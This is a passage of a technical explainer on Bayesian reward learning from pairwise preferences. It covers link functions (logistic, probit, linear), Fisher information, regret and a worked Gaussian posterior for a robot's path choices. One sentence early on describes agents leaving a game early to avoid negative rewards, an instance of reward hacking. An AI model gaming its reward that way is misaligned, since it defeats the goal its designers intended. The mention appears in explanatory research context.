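# Bayesian reward learning from pairwise preferences: link functions, posteriors and exploration

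## Learning a reward from comparisons: the background

Bayesian reward learning from pairwise preferences is a family of methods for inferring what a person wants from their choices between pairs of outcomes. The learner is a program, called an agent, that sees each pair and the person's choice but never receives a score for its own behaviour. From these choices it computes a probability distribution over the reward functions that could have led to them. The distribution gives a best guess at the reward and a measure of how wrong that guess might be, and the agent can use that measure to decide what to try or ask next. The statistical side of the idea dates back at least to 1927, when the psychometrician L. L. Thurstone published a mathematical treatment of paired comparisons. The other side comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act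 by trial and error.

### States, actions and rewards

Lambert's (2026) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* introduces the vocabulary with a thermostat. The *state* is the current room temperature, such as 65°F, and the *action* is to turn the heater on or off. After each action the agent (the thermostat) receives a *reward* of +1 if the room is within two degrees of a 70°F target and 0 otherwise. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state, such as "on below 70°F, off otherwise". It may also be random, assigning each action a probability. The *transition dynamics* are how fast the room warms and cools. The agent can influence the temperature but cannot change these dynamics. At first it turns the heater on and off regardless of the temperature. Over many attempts it shifts towards the actions that brought more reward.

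A *trajectory* is the record of one run: a state, the action taken there, the next state, and so on to the end. Adding up the rewards along it gives a single number for the whole run. Many formulations shrink later rewards by a discount factor between 0 and 1, but Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use the plain sum, and they write it in a form that makes the later mathematics much easier. They describe each trajectory by a list of counts $x$, its *features*, with one entry for every combination of state and action. Each entry records how often the trajectory visited that combination. A second list of the same length, $r$, holds the reward for one visit to each. The total is then

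$$u(\tau) = r^\top x = r_1 x_1 + r_2 x_2 + \dots + r_d x_d .$$

This total is the trajectory's *latent utility*, latent because nobody observes it directly. Features other than visit counts also work, as long as the agent can compute $x$ for any trajectory, so that the reward vector $r$ is the only unknown in the formula.

### Why ask for comparisons

A designer can write a thermostat's reward in one line, but a reward for scrambling an egg is harder to write. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot learning this task, where the reward would have to be some function of the robot's sensor readings and it is unclear which. Using a rough approximation is risky because the agent will optimise that instead. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) mentions agents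 that left a game early to avoid negative rewards, an example of reward hacking. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) adds that the choice of reward affects how quickly the agent learns as well as what it learns.

A person could instead demonstrate the task, if they can do it. But nobody can easily demonstrate how a robot with many joints and a non-human body should move. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that even when people can give demonstrations, they often don't show the behaviour they would want from a machine. To compare two outcomes, a person only has to recognise the better one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) observe in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that it is often much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one.

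Another option is to ask people for scores, such as marks out of ten. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested this with seven tasks on a crowdsourcing site, each with 100 people randomly assigned to score items or to compare them. They then turned the scores into comparisons and counted errors. Direct comparison gave fewer errors on all seven tasks. The error rate was 17% for comparison against 46% for scoring on distances between cities, and 6% against 18% on areas of circles. On advertising taglines the gap was small, at 29% against 31%, and because taglines have no right answer, "error" there means disagreement between people. Scoring also took longer on every task, by a factor of about 1.4 to 3.6. The researchers' explanation is that people do not compare two things by scoring each one and checking which score is higher, so although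 any two scores can be turned into a comparison, people's scores do not contain everything their direct comparisons do.

Scores are also hard to calibrate, because generous and strict raters use the same scale differently. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) notes that a rater's bias may also drift over time. A comparison between two outcomes is not affected by a bias that raises or lowers both scores equally.

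Comparisons are not always better than scores. One comparison carries at most one bit of information, while a score from 0 to 100 can carry several. Shah and colleagues proved that, for a fixed range of qualities and a fixed noise level, the worst-case estimation error falls at the same rate for both methods as the number of answers grows. Which method is more accurate therefore depends on how much less noisy comparisons are than scores. Christiano and colleagues found people's comparisons far more consistent than their scores. When they replaced the people with a program that had access to the true reward, learning from comparisons worked much better than learning from total rewards on simulated robots, but neither was consistently better on Atari games.

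A person who prefers one trajectory to another also hasn't indicated which of its many actions made the difference. Working that out is called *credit assignment*, and it is a large part of why the agent needs a model of rewards for individual states and actions rather than a ranking of whole trajectories.

### Two names and a difference of scale

*Preference-based reinforcement learning* is the older name for this setting; Kaufmann and colleagues trace it to two independent papers from 2011. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, started as another name for much the same thing. Researchers now often use it more broadly, to include feedback such as corrections and written comments, and it is best known as a way of training language models. Developers fit a *reward model*, usually a neural network that scores a response, to people's choices between responses, and then train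 the language model to score well on it. The prompt serves as the state, and the whole response is usually treated as one action. The two traditions differ greatly in scale. Christiano and colleagues used 700 human comparisons for each simulated robotics task, 900 to teach a simulated robot to do backflips and 5,500 for each Atari game. By Lambert's account, the reward model for InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, used 33,000 prompts, and Tülu 3, an open training recipe, uses about a million preference pairs. Language models also involve more unknowns. Liu and colleagues list 4,096 features per response for a model with seven billion parameters, a small model by current standards. The judge need not be human at either scale. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), a vision-language model compares the attempts of a simulated robot arm.

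### An example with two paths

Two features are enough to show how the mathematics works. A robot can take path A, with features $(1,0)$, or path B, with features $(0,1)$. The first feature could be, say, a stretch of gravel and the second a stretch of grass. The reward vector $r = (r_1, r_2)$ then holds the values of crossing the gravel and the grass. The robot is given both feature vectors but not $r$. It takes both paths, and a person who watched says which was better. There are no ties, and the person can make mistakes.

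### From answers to a posterior

Before the first answer, the agent needs a *prior*, written $p(r)$: a probability distribution that expresses which reward vectors are plausible to begin with. It also needs a *likelihood*, $p(D \mid r)$, which is the probability that the person would give the observed answers $D$ if $r$ were the true reward. Bayes' rule combines the two into the *posterior*, the distribution over reward vectors after taking the answers into account:

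$$p(r \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid r)\, p(r)}{p(D)} \;\propto\; p(r) \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid r),$$

where $y_i$ is the $i$-th answer. The denominator $p(D)$ is the same for every $r$ and only makes the probabilities add up to one. The product on the right assumes that, once $r$ is fixed, one answer has no influence on another.

If the person prefers path A, the rule multiplies the weight of every candidate $r$ by the probability of that answer under $r$, so candidates under which A is better gain weight relative to the rest. Those under which B is better lose weight but keep some, because people sometimes choose the worse option. How much they lose depends on the *link function*, which turns a difference in utility into a choice probability. The posterior after one answer is the prior for the next.

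In *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2025) apply the rule to comparisons collected before the agent starts acting. They include an extra factor for the trajectories themselves, because trajectories produced by a skilled person are evidence about what that person values, regardless of which one won the comparison.

A more common shortcut is maximum likelihood estimation, which keeps only the reward function that makes the observed answers most probable. Both Liu and colleagues and Kaufmann and colleagues describe it. It takes less computation, but it discards the information about how many other reward functions would have fitted almost as well.

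Agnihotri and colleagues use a *Gaussian* prior, the bell curve extended to several dimensions. Two objects specify it completely, a mean vector $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$. For two rewards they are

$$\mu = \begin{pmatrix} \mu_1 \\ \mu_2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} \sigma_1^2 & \sigma_{12} \\ \sigma_{12} & \sigma_2^2 \end{pmatrix},$$

and the density is proportional to $\exp\!\big(-\tfrac12 (r-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (r-\mu)\big)$. The mean is the centre of the distribution and its most probable point. The variances $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$ measure the uncertainty about each reward taken separately. The covariance $\sigma_{12}$ measures how the two are tied together: if it is positive, learning that $r_1$ is higher than expected should also raise the estimate of $r_2$. It is tempting to ignore this last number, but with comparisons it does a lot of work.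 An agent can be fairly sure of the gap between two rewards while having little idea of either one, and the variances alone cannot express that.

### Uncertainty and noise

The spread of the posterior is *epistemic uncertainty*, which means uncertainty that more data could reduce. It is different from noise in the answers, which remains however much data the agent collects. Someone who finds the two paths about equally good may choose A today and B tomorrow, and their next answer will stay unpredictable, just as the next toss of a coin does even after ten thousand tosses have shown its bias quite precisely. An agent that confuses noise with epistemic uncertainty can waste its questions on near-ties, where the answers stay unpredictable long after they stop being informative.

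Choosing a noise model requires a judgement about how people make errors. Christiano and colleagues assume a 10% chance that the person answers at random, reasoning that human raters keep making some errors however large the difference between the options. Agnihotri and colleagues describe a rater's competence with two parameters. The first, $\beta$, is how deliberately the rater chooses. At $\beta = 0$ the answers are coin flips, and at large $\beta$ the rater almost always picks the trajectory they themselves value more. The second, $\lambda$, is how well the rater knows the true reward. The rater's own reward vector is drawn from a Gaussian centred on the true one, with variance $1/\lambda^2$ in each entry.

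This second kind of error is hard to classify as either uncertainty or noise. Asking the same rater again averages out careless answers but doesn't correct a mistaken view of the reward. With enough questions, the agent would learn that rater's view very accurately, including its mistakes. Reducing the error would require other raters or another source of evidence.

### Exploration and regret

An agent that is uncertain about the reward has to choose between *exploitation*, acting on its current best guess, and *exploration*, trying something else to learn more. If the person picks path A by mistake in the first comparison and the robot takes only path A from then on, it will never discover the mistake. But if it keeps alternating between the two paths forever, it will take the worse one half the time.

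*Regret* puts a price on this. It is the utility the agent loses, summed over time, compared with always following the best policy. Novoseller and colleagues have the agent run two trajectories in each round, one from each of two policies, and ask which was better. They count the loss on both. Writing $V(\pi)$ for the expected utility of a policy $\pi$, and $\pi^*$ for the best policy, the regret after $N$ rounds is

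$$\text{Regret}(N) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big[\, 2V(\pi^*) - V(\pi_{i1}) - V(\pi_{i2}) \,\big].$$

Their theoretical results concern the *Bayesian* regret, which is the average of this quantity over the prior. If it grows more slowly than $N$, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. This is harder to achieve with comparisons than with numerical rewards, because the agent has to run two full trajectories and learns only about the difference between them.

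Cumulative regret is the right measure when the agent learns while acting and every bad trial does some harm, as in a clinical trial or when a robot works with a person. In other settings the agent learns first and acts later, so only the final policy counts. The measure is then *simple regret*, the gap in expected utility between that policy and the best one. The only loss from a terrible trajectory during learning is the time and the question it used. Agnihotri and colleagues argue that language model training fits this second setting, because evaluation tends to focus on the finished system.

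Methods also differ in which resource they treat as scarce. Novoseller and colleagues assume that running a trajectory takes as many resources as asking about it. Christiano and colleagues worked with simulators, where trajectories are easy to generate but human time is limited, and they needed feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. *UBP2* (2026) also assumes a limited number of questions and treats choosing them as part of exploration. When questions are limited, it can make sense to run a trajectory that is probably bad, if a comparison involving it would resolve an uncertainty about the reward that matters for the final policy.

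## From utility difference to choice probability: linear, logistic and probit links

Bayes' rule needs the probability of each answer under each candidate reward vector. A link function supplies it. Novoseller and colleagues state the usual assumption in a general form:

$$P(\tau_2 \succ \tau_1) = \tfrac12 + g(u), \qquad u = r^\top x_2 - r^\top x_1 = r^\top x .$$

The symbol $\succ$ means "is preferred to", $u$ is the difference in latent utility between the two trajectories, and $x = x_2 - x_1$ is their *feature difference*. The function $g$ must be non-decreasing, so that raising a trajectory's utility never makes the person less likely to choose it. It must also be odd ($g(-u) = -g(u)$), so that the probabilities of the two answers add to one. When the utilities are equal, $u = 0$ and the two answers are equally likely. In the example of the gravel and grass paths, taking A as $\tau_2$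 and B as $\tau_1$ gives $x = (1,-1)$ and $u = r_1 - r_2$.

We write $p(u)$ for the choice probability $\tfrac12 + g(u)$. Statisticians often use "link function" for the inverse map, from the probability back to $u$, and the names "logit" and "probit" come from that usage.

The simplest choice of $g$ is a step function, which equals $\tfrac12$ when $u$ is positive, $-\tfrac12$ when it is negative and 0 at a tie. This describes a person who never makes a mistake. Each answer rules out every reward vector that ranks the pair the other way, so a single mistake makes the agent permanently discard the true reward. Someone who slightly prefers gravel also gives the same answers as someone who strongly prefers it, so the agent learns which path the person prefers but not directly by how much. With a smoother link, the agent can estimate the size of the gap from how often the person picks the worse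 path.

### Random utility and the probit link

In 1927 Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, started from the observation that people give different answers about the same pair on different occasions. He concluded that the impression an object makes, such as the apparent excellence of a handwriting specimen, fluctuates around a typical value. In modern notation, the person perceives trajectory $i$ as having utility $u_i + \varepsilon_i$, where $\varepsilon_i$ is a random error, and chooses whichever looks better at that moment. Then

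$$P(\tau_2 \succ \tau_1) = P(u_2 + \varepsilon_2 > u_1 + \varepsilon_1) = P(\varepsilon_1 - \varepsilon_2 < u).$$

So $p(u)$ is the cumulative distribution function of the difference between the two errors, and choosing a noise distribution amounts to choosing a link.

Thurstone chose Gaussian noise. If the errors are independent and each has standard deviation $\sigma$, their difference is Gaussian with variance $2\sigma^2$, and the result is the *probit* link:

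$$p(u) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{u}{\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve. Thurstone used this relation in reverse, to get from observed proportions to distances on a psychological scale. In the simplest version of his law, the distance between two specimens is 1.4142 times the number of standard deviations that corresponds to the observed proportion. If 84% of judgments favour the first specimen, that number is about 1, so the specimens are about 1.41 units apart. The constant is the $\sqrt2$ in the formula above.

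### Gumbel noise and the logistic link

The *logistic* link comes from a different noise distribution, the Gumbel, which is lopsided, with a longer tail towards high values. Its cumulative distribution function is $\exp(-e^{-z/c})$, where $c$ sets the spread. Writing $\pi_i = e^{u_i/c}$, the perceived utility of trajectory $i$ has distribution function $F_i(z) = \exp(-\pi_i e^{-z/c})$. Trajectory 2 wins if its perceived utility is some value $z$ and that of trajectory 1 is below $z$. Adding up over all $z$, and substituting $s = e^{-z/c}$, gives

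$$P(\tau_2 \succ \tau_1) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} F_1(z)\, F_2'(z)\, dz = \int_0^\infty \pi_2\, e^{-(\pi_1+\pi_2)s}\, ds = \frac{\pi_2}{\pi_1+\pi_2} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u/c}} .$$

This is the *Bradley-Terry model*, named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already used it in 1928 to rate chess players, according to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023). In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived the same formula from an axiom about choice, so some researchers call it the Bradley-Terry-Luce model. It is now the standard link for reward models in language model training.

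The constant $c$, called the *temperature*, divides the utility difference, so a larger $c$ means noisier choices. For a difference of $u = 1$, people choose the better trajectory 73% of the time at $c = 1$, 62% at $c = 2$ and 52% at $c = 10$. At $c = 0.001$ the link is practically the noiseless step. Novoseller and colleagues simulated people at all four of these temperatures. For one task, in which a weak car has to climb out of a valley, they used values up to 100 because total rewards differ by much larger amounts. A temperature is therefore hard to interpret without the scale of the utilities, and the two cannot be estimated separately from choices alone. The usual formula for chess ratings is the logistic link with a temperature of about 174 rating points, which gives a player with a 200-point advantage an expected score of 76%.

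Gumbel noise is mathematically convenient, and it also has a possible psychological explanation. Hamilton and colleagues report a 1967 argument by Thompson and Singh in which an impression is made up of many small independent stimuli. If the person responds to their average, the impression is close to Gaussian and the link is probit. If the person responds to the strongest one, the impression follows a Gumbel distribution for many kinds of stimuli, and the link is logistic. By analogy, one rater might judge a trajectory by the overall run and another by its most striking moment, but pairwise choices can't confirm such an explanation. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, proved that other noise distributions lead to exactly the same logistic probabilities for pairs. The Gumbel is the unique distribution that fits Luce's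 axiom only when people choose among three options.

One argument for the logistic link does not depend on psychology. Among all the choice probabilities that reproduce how many comparisons each option won, the Bradley-Terry ones have the highest entropy, which roughly means that they add the fewest further assumptions. This is a reason to use the link as a default, but it is not evidence that people choose according to it.

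### The linear link

Researchers adopted the *linear* link in preference learning for mathematical convenience. It comes from work on *dueling bandits*, a problem in which a learner repeatedly picks two options and sees only which one wins. In the ordinary bandit problem, the learner picks one option and receives a numerical payoff. Ailon, Karnin and Joachims (2014) wanted to reuse algorithms for the ordinary problem, so in *Reducing Dueling Bandits to Cardinal Bandits* they assumed that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that an option with utility $v$ beats one with utility $w$ with probability $(1 + v - w)/2$.

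Suppose the learner draws each option's opponent at random from a fixed distribution with average utility $\bar w$, and counts a win as 1 and a loss as 0. Under the linear link, an option with average utility $v$ then has an expected score of $(1 + v - \bar w)/2$. This score is linear in $v$, so an ordinary bandit algorithm can find the best option by treating wins as payoffs. This method depends on the link being linear, because with a curved link the average chance of beating several opponents generally differs from the chance of beating an opponent of average utility.

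Novoseller and colleagues adopted the linear link for their regret analysis and wrote it as

$$g(u) = cu, \qquad -\frac{1}{2c} \le u \le \frac{1}{2c} .$$

Here $c$ is a slope, so a larger $c$ means less noise, the opposite of a temperature. Novoseller and colleagues then set it to 1 by changing the units of the reward. The limits on $u$ matter more, because beyond them the formula gives probabilities below 0 or above 1. The slope must therefore be shallow enough for the largest possible difference. In their simulations, they divided $u$ by twice the product of the number of steps in a trajectory and the gap between the highest and lowest reward. This always keeps the probabilities between 0 and 1, but it makes the simulated person very unreliable. When two trajectories differ by a tenth of the theoretical maximum, the simulated person prefers the better one only 55% of the time.

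As a description of people the linear link is hard to defend. In the random-utility picture it requires the difference between the two errors to be uniformly distributed, and no pair of independent errors with the same distribution can produce that. (Two uniform errors have a triangular difference.) The link makes more sense as an approximation to the logistic for small differences. At temperature 1, expanding the logistic around zero gives

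$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}} = \frac12 + \frac{u}{4} - \frac{u^3}{48} + \dots$$

The logistic link has slope $\tfrac{1}{4c}$ at zero, where $c$ is the temperature, so its slope is $\tfrac14$ at temperature 1. The table shows the probability of choosing the better trajectory under a linear link with slope $\tfrac14$, the logistic link at temperature 1, and a probit link scaled to have the same slope at zero.

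| Utility difference $u$ | Linear | Logistic | Probit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.622 | 0.623 |
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.731 | 0.735 |
| 1.5 | 0.875 | 0.818 | 0.826 |
| 2 | 1.000 | 0.881 | 0.895 |
| 4 | not defined | 0.982 | 0.994 |
| 6 | not defined | 0.9975 | 0.9999 |

Up to a utility difference of about 1, the linear link is within two percentage points of the logistic. At 2, the linear link makes the answer certain, while the logistic still allows one mistake in eight. The logistic and probit columns stay close throughout, and Hamilton and colleagues note that models fitted with the two are usually very similar in practice. They differ mainly in the probability they assign to rare mistakes. At $u = 6$, the person picks the worse trajectory about once in 400 comparisons under the logistic link and about once in 12,000 under the probit, so a single careless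 answer about a pair with a large utility difference can shift a probit posterior much further than a logistic one.

The links also make different predictions about pairs that nobody has compared. Suppose a person prefers A to B 80% of the time and B to C 80% of the time. Under the logistic link, the two odds of 4 to 1 multiply to 16 to 1, so the person should prefer A to C 94% of the time. The probit link gives 95%. Under the linear link, the margins above one half add up to give 110%, so no linear link can describe this person, whatever its slope.

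### How much the agent learns from one answer

The slope of the link also determines how much an answer tells the agent about $u$. The standard measure is the *Fisher information*. Let $y$ be 1 if the person chooses trajectory 2 and 0 otherwise. The log-likelihood of the answer and its derivative are

$$\ell(u) = y\log p(u) + (1-y)\log(1-p(u)), \qquad \ell'(u) = \frac{p'(u)\,\big(y - p(u)\big)}{p(u)\,(1-p(u))} .$$

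The derivative measures how strongly the answer pushes the estimate of $u$ up or down. Its average is zero at the true $u$, and the Fisher information is its variance. Since $y$ has variance $p(1-p)$,

$$I(u) = \frac{p'(u)^2}{p(u)\,(1-p(u))} .$$

The numerator is large when a small change in $u$ changes the choice probability a lot. The denominator measures the noise in the answer. After a large number $n$ of answers about the same pair, the standard error of the estimated $u$ is roughly $1/\sqrt{n\,I(u)}$.

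For the logistic link at temperature 1, $p' = p(1-p)$, so the information is $p(1-p)$. For the linear link with slope $\tfrac14$, the information is $1/(4-u^2)$.

| Utility difference $u$ | Linear | Logistic | Probit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.197 | 0.216 |
| 1.9 | 2.56 | 0.113 | 0.147 |
| 2 | unbounded | 0.105 | 0.138 |
| 4 | not defined | 0.018 | 0.019 |
| 6 | not defined | 0.0025 | 0.0005 |

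The logistic and linear links treat ties alike but differ in how the informativeness of a comparison changes with the utility difference $u$. Under the logistic link, a comparison with $u = 6$ gives about a hundredth as much information as a near-tie, because the person will almost certainly pick the better trajectory whether the difference is 5, 6 or 7. This flattening of the choice probability is called *saturation*. Under the linear link, the choice probability keeps changing at the same rate while the noise shrinks to zero, so the most lopsided comparisons are the most informative.

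On this point the logistic link is more believable. The linear link's high values depend on people becoming perfectly reliable once the utility difference reaches a fixed size, but real raters still make careless errors. If 10% of answers are random, as Christiano and colleagues assume, lopsided comparisons are even less useful than the logistic column suggests, with the information at $u = 4$ falling from 0.018 to about 0.004. An agent that chose its questions using the linear formula would keep asking about pairs whose answer is obvious.

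Thurstone already recognized that proportions near 0 or 1 are poor evidence. He weighted each observed proportion $p$ by the squared standard normal density at the corresponding point, divided by $p(1-p)$. This is the Fisher information of a probit answer, up to a constant factor. The formula gives a proportion of 0.55 about nine times the weight of 0.99, the two values in his own example.

Temperature changes this trade-off, because with temperature $c$ the logistic information becomes $p(1-p)/c^2$. Halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 quadruples the information at a tie ($u = 0$), from 0.25 to 1, but reduces it at $u = 4$ from 0.018 to about 0.001. A careful rater, whose temperature is low, is therefore more useful than a careless one for measuring small utility differences but less useful for large ones.

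An agent should not simply look for ties, because $I(u)$ is information about the utility difference of one pair, regardless of how much the agent already knows about that difference. To learn about the reward vector $r$, the agent also needs to compare trajectories with different features, because the information about $r$ is the matrix $I(u)\,x x^\top$, which is zero when $x$ is zero. Ailon and colleagues point out the extreme case, in which the learner compares the best option with itself and the answer is a fair coin toss that contains no information.

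### What the links assume about people

Every link of the form $\tfrac12 + g(u)$ makes the choice probability depend only on the difference in utility. Thurstone's full law is less restrictive because it gives each object's error its own standard deviation, $\sigma_1$ or $\sigma_2$, and allows a correlation $\rho$ between the two errors. The noise in a comparison then has standard deviation $\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2}$. If two trajectories differ in utility by 1 and have independent errors of standard deviation 1, the person picks the better one 76% of the time. If one of the trajectories is confusing to watch and its error has standard deviation 3, this falls to 62%, although the utilities have not changed. A model with a single temperature would therefore underestimate the difference in utility.

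The correlation also matters. Thurstone mentions that a judge in a generous mood may overrate both specimens, which makes the correlation positive, and that an unusually fine specimen may make the other look worse, a contrast effect that makes it negative. For complex objects such as handwriting, he expected the contrast effect to be slight and thought it safe to set the correlation to zero.

Pooling answers from several people requires the further assumption that the group behaves like a single judge whose judgments fluctuate. Thurstone thought this was safe unless the group "is split in some curious way" by prejudices. If half the raters strongly prefer gravel and the other half strongly prefer grass, each option is chosen 50% of the time and the estimated utility difference is zero, although nobody is indifferent. The assumption is therefore a serious restriction for reward models trained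 on answers from many raters.

One derivation of the logistic link relies on Luce's axiom, which requires the ratio between the probabilities of choosing two options to stay the same whatever other options are available. Luce expected this to hold for simple decisions but to fail for complex ones that people make in stages, first picking a category and then an option within it.

Using utilities implies *transitivity*. If A is better than B by $u_1$ and B is better than C by $u_2$, then A is better than C by $u_1 + u_2$. Since $g$ never decreases, the person must prefer A to C at least as reliably as they prefer A to B or B to C. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) calls this condition strong stochastic transitivity. A person can still occasionally answer in a circle by chance, choosing A over B, B over C and C over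 A. The logistic link predicts that this circle and its reverse are equally common, so a clear surplus of one direction would be evidence against that link.

Real choices do not always satisfy the condition. Ailon and colleagues reproduce a table of win rates for six ways of ranking search results, estimated from a working search engine. Ranking function C beat D with probability 0.54, and D beat E with probability 0.54, so C should have beaten E at least that often, but the estimate was 0.51. D and F were level, even though D beat E and E beat F. These margins are small, and some of the discrepancies may be sampling error, but no assignment of utilities reproduces the estimates exactly under any of the links.

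Busa-Fekete and colleagues describe algorithms that make much weaker assumptions. Some require only a *Condorcet winner*, an option that beats every other option more than half the time. The search engine data have one, so such an algorithm can find the best of six ranking functions without assuming utilities. However, it does not infer a reward function that an agent could use to evaluate a trajectory nobody has compared.

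## The Gaussian posterior under the linear link

With the linear link, learning a reward from preferences becomes a linear regression, and the posterior has a formula short enough to work out by hand. This depends on how the agent codes the answers. Novoseller and colleagues set the label $y$ to $+\tfrac12$ if the person prefers trajectory 2 and to $-\tfrac12$ if they prefer trajectory 1. With the slope of the link set to 1, the person chooses trajectory 2 with probability $\tfrac12 + r^\top x$, where $x$ is the feature difference. The expected label is then

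$$\mathbb{E}[y] = \tfrac12\left(\tfrac12 + r^\top x\right) - \tfrac12\left(\tfrac12 - r^\top x\right) = r^\top x .$$

Each answer is a noisy measurement of the utility difference, $y = r^\top x + \eta$, where the error $\eta$ has mean zero. The noise is large, because the label is half a unit from zero even when the true difference is 0.05. Over many answers the errors average out, and recovering $r$ from the pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ is a linear regression problem. Swapping the two trajectories changes the sign of both $x$ and $y$, so it doesn't matter which one the agent calls trajectory 2.

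### The estimate and the precision matrix

Suppose for the moment that the errors are Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$, and that the prior on $r$ is a Gaussian centred on zero with variance $\sigma^2/\lambda$ in every direction. Up to a constant, the negative logarithm of the posterior is

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(y_i - r^\top x_i\right)^2 + \lambda\, r^\top r\right].$$

The sum penalises reward vectors that fit the answers badly, and the last term penalises large rewards. Setting the derivative with respect to $r$ to zero gives the most probable reward vector:

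$$\hat r = M^{-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_i, \qquad M = \lambda I + \sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i x_i^\top .$$

This is ridge regression. The expression is quadratic in $r$, so the posterior is Gaussian, $\mathcal N(\hat r, \sigma^2 M^{-1})$. The matrix $M$ is the *precision matrix* (up to the factor $\sigma^2$). Each comparison adds $x x^\top$ to it, which narrows the posterior along the direction $x$. The agent only needs to store $M$ and the running sum of $y_i x_i$, not the individual answers. It can use a standard identity to update $M^{-1}$ in roughly $d^2$ operations per answer, where $d$ is the number of features.

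The labels do not appear in $M$, so the width of this posterior depends on which pairs the agent asked about but not on the person's answers.

For their proofs, Novoseller and colleagues require $\lambda \ge 1$ and draw reward vectors from a wider distribution with the same centre,

$$\tilde r \sim \mathcal N\!\left(\hat r,\ \beta^2 M^{-1}\right),$$

where the *inflation factor* $\beta$ takes the place of $\sigma$ and grows slowly with the number of answers.

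### The two paths, worked through

In the example of the gravel and grass paths, the feature difference is $x = (1,-1)$. Take $\lambda = 1$ and $\sigma = 1$, so that each reward starts with variance 1. The person prefers path A once:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M^{-1} = \frac13\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \hat r = M^{-1}\begin{pmatrix} \tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac16 \\ -\tfrac16 \end{pmatrix}.$$

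The estimated utility difference is $\tfrac13$, so the agent now predicts that the person will choose A with probability $\tfrac12 + \tfrac13 \approx 0.83$.

The variance of each reward has fallen only from 1 to $\tfrac23$, but the two rewards now have a positive covariance of $\tfrac13$. The variance is $\tfrac13$ along $(1,-1)$, which measures how much better gravel is than grass. It is still 1 along $(1,1)$, which raises or lowers both rewards together, and no number of comparisons between these paths would reduce that variance.

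After $n$ unanimous wins for A, $M = I + n\,x x^\top$, and

$$\hat r_1 - \hat r_2 = \frac{n}{1+2n}, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(r_1 - r_2) = x^\top M^{-1} x = \frac{2}{1+2n}.$$

The estimate approaches $\tfrac12$ as $n$ grows, which is the difference at which the person always chooses A under the linear link. If A wins only $k$ of the $n$ comparisons, the estimated difference is $(2k-n)/(1+2n)$ but the variance does not change, so the agent is as uncertain after ten straight wins as after a five-five split.

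### Credit assignment from visit counts

These formulas also apply when a path has several features. If $x$ holds visit counts, the same regression estimates which parts of a trajectory account for the answer.

Suppose there is a third kind of ground, mud, and every trajectory crosses three stretches. The features count stretches of gravel, grass and mud in that order. The person first prefers gravel–grass–mud to mud–mud–mud. The counts are $(1,1,1)$ and $(0,0,3)$, so $x = (1,1,-2)$. For a first answer, the estimate simplifies to $y\,x/(\lambda + x^\top x)$, which divides the credit in proportion to the difference in counts. With $\lambda = 1$ this gives

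$$\hat r = \tfrac{1}{14}(1,\,1,\,-2) \approx (0.07,\ 0.07,\ -0.14).$$

Mud gets the blame, and gravel and grass share the credit equally because nothing yet separates them. Next the person prefers gravel–gravel–mud to gravel–grass–mud. The stretches that both trajectories contain cancel, leaving $x = (1,-1,0)$, and the estimate becomes

$$\hat r \approx (0.24,\ -0.10,\ -0.14).$$

The agent now ranks gravel well above grass and grass slightly above mud, although the person has never judged a stretch on its own.

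RiverSwim, one of the benchmarks that Novoseller and colleagues used, has six states and two actions, so the regression has 12 unknown rewards, one for each state-action pair. For Mountain Car, they divided position and velocity into ten intervals each and allowed three actions, which gives 300 unknown rewards. The model uses only the number of times each pair occurs, not the order, so it can't represent a preference for gravel only when it comes after mud unless the designer adds a feature for it.

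### What the inflation factor is for

The posterior $\mathcal N(\hat r, \sigma^2 M^{-1})$ is only as good as the assumed noise level. The factor $\beta$ comes from a theorem by Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári that does not assume Gaussian noise. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true reward vector satisfies

$$(\hat r - r)^\top M\, (\hat r - r) \le \beta^2$$

after every answer, where

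$$\beta = R\sqrt{2\log\frac{\sqrt{\det M}}{\lambda^{d/2}\,\delta}} + \sqrt{\lambda}\, S .$$

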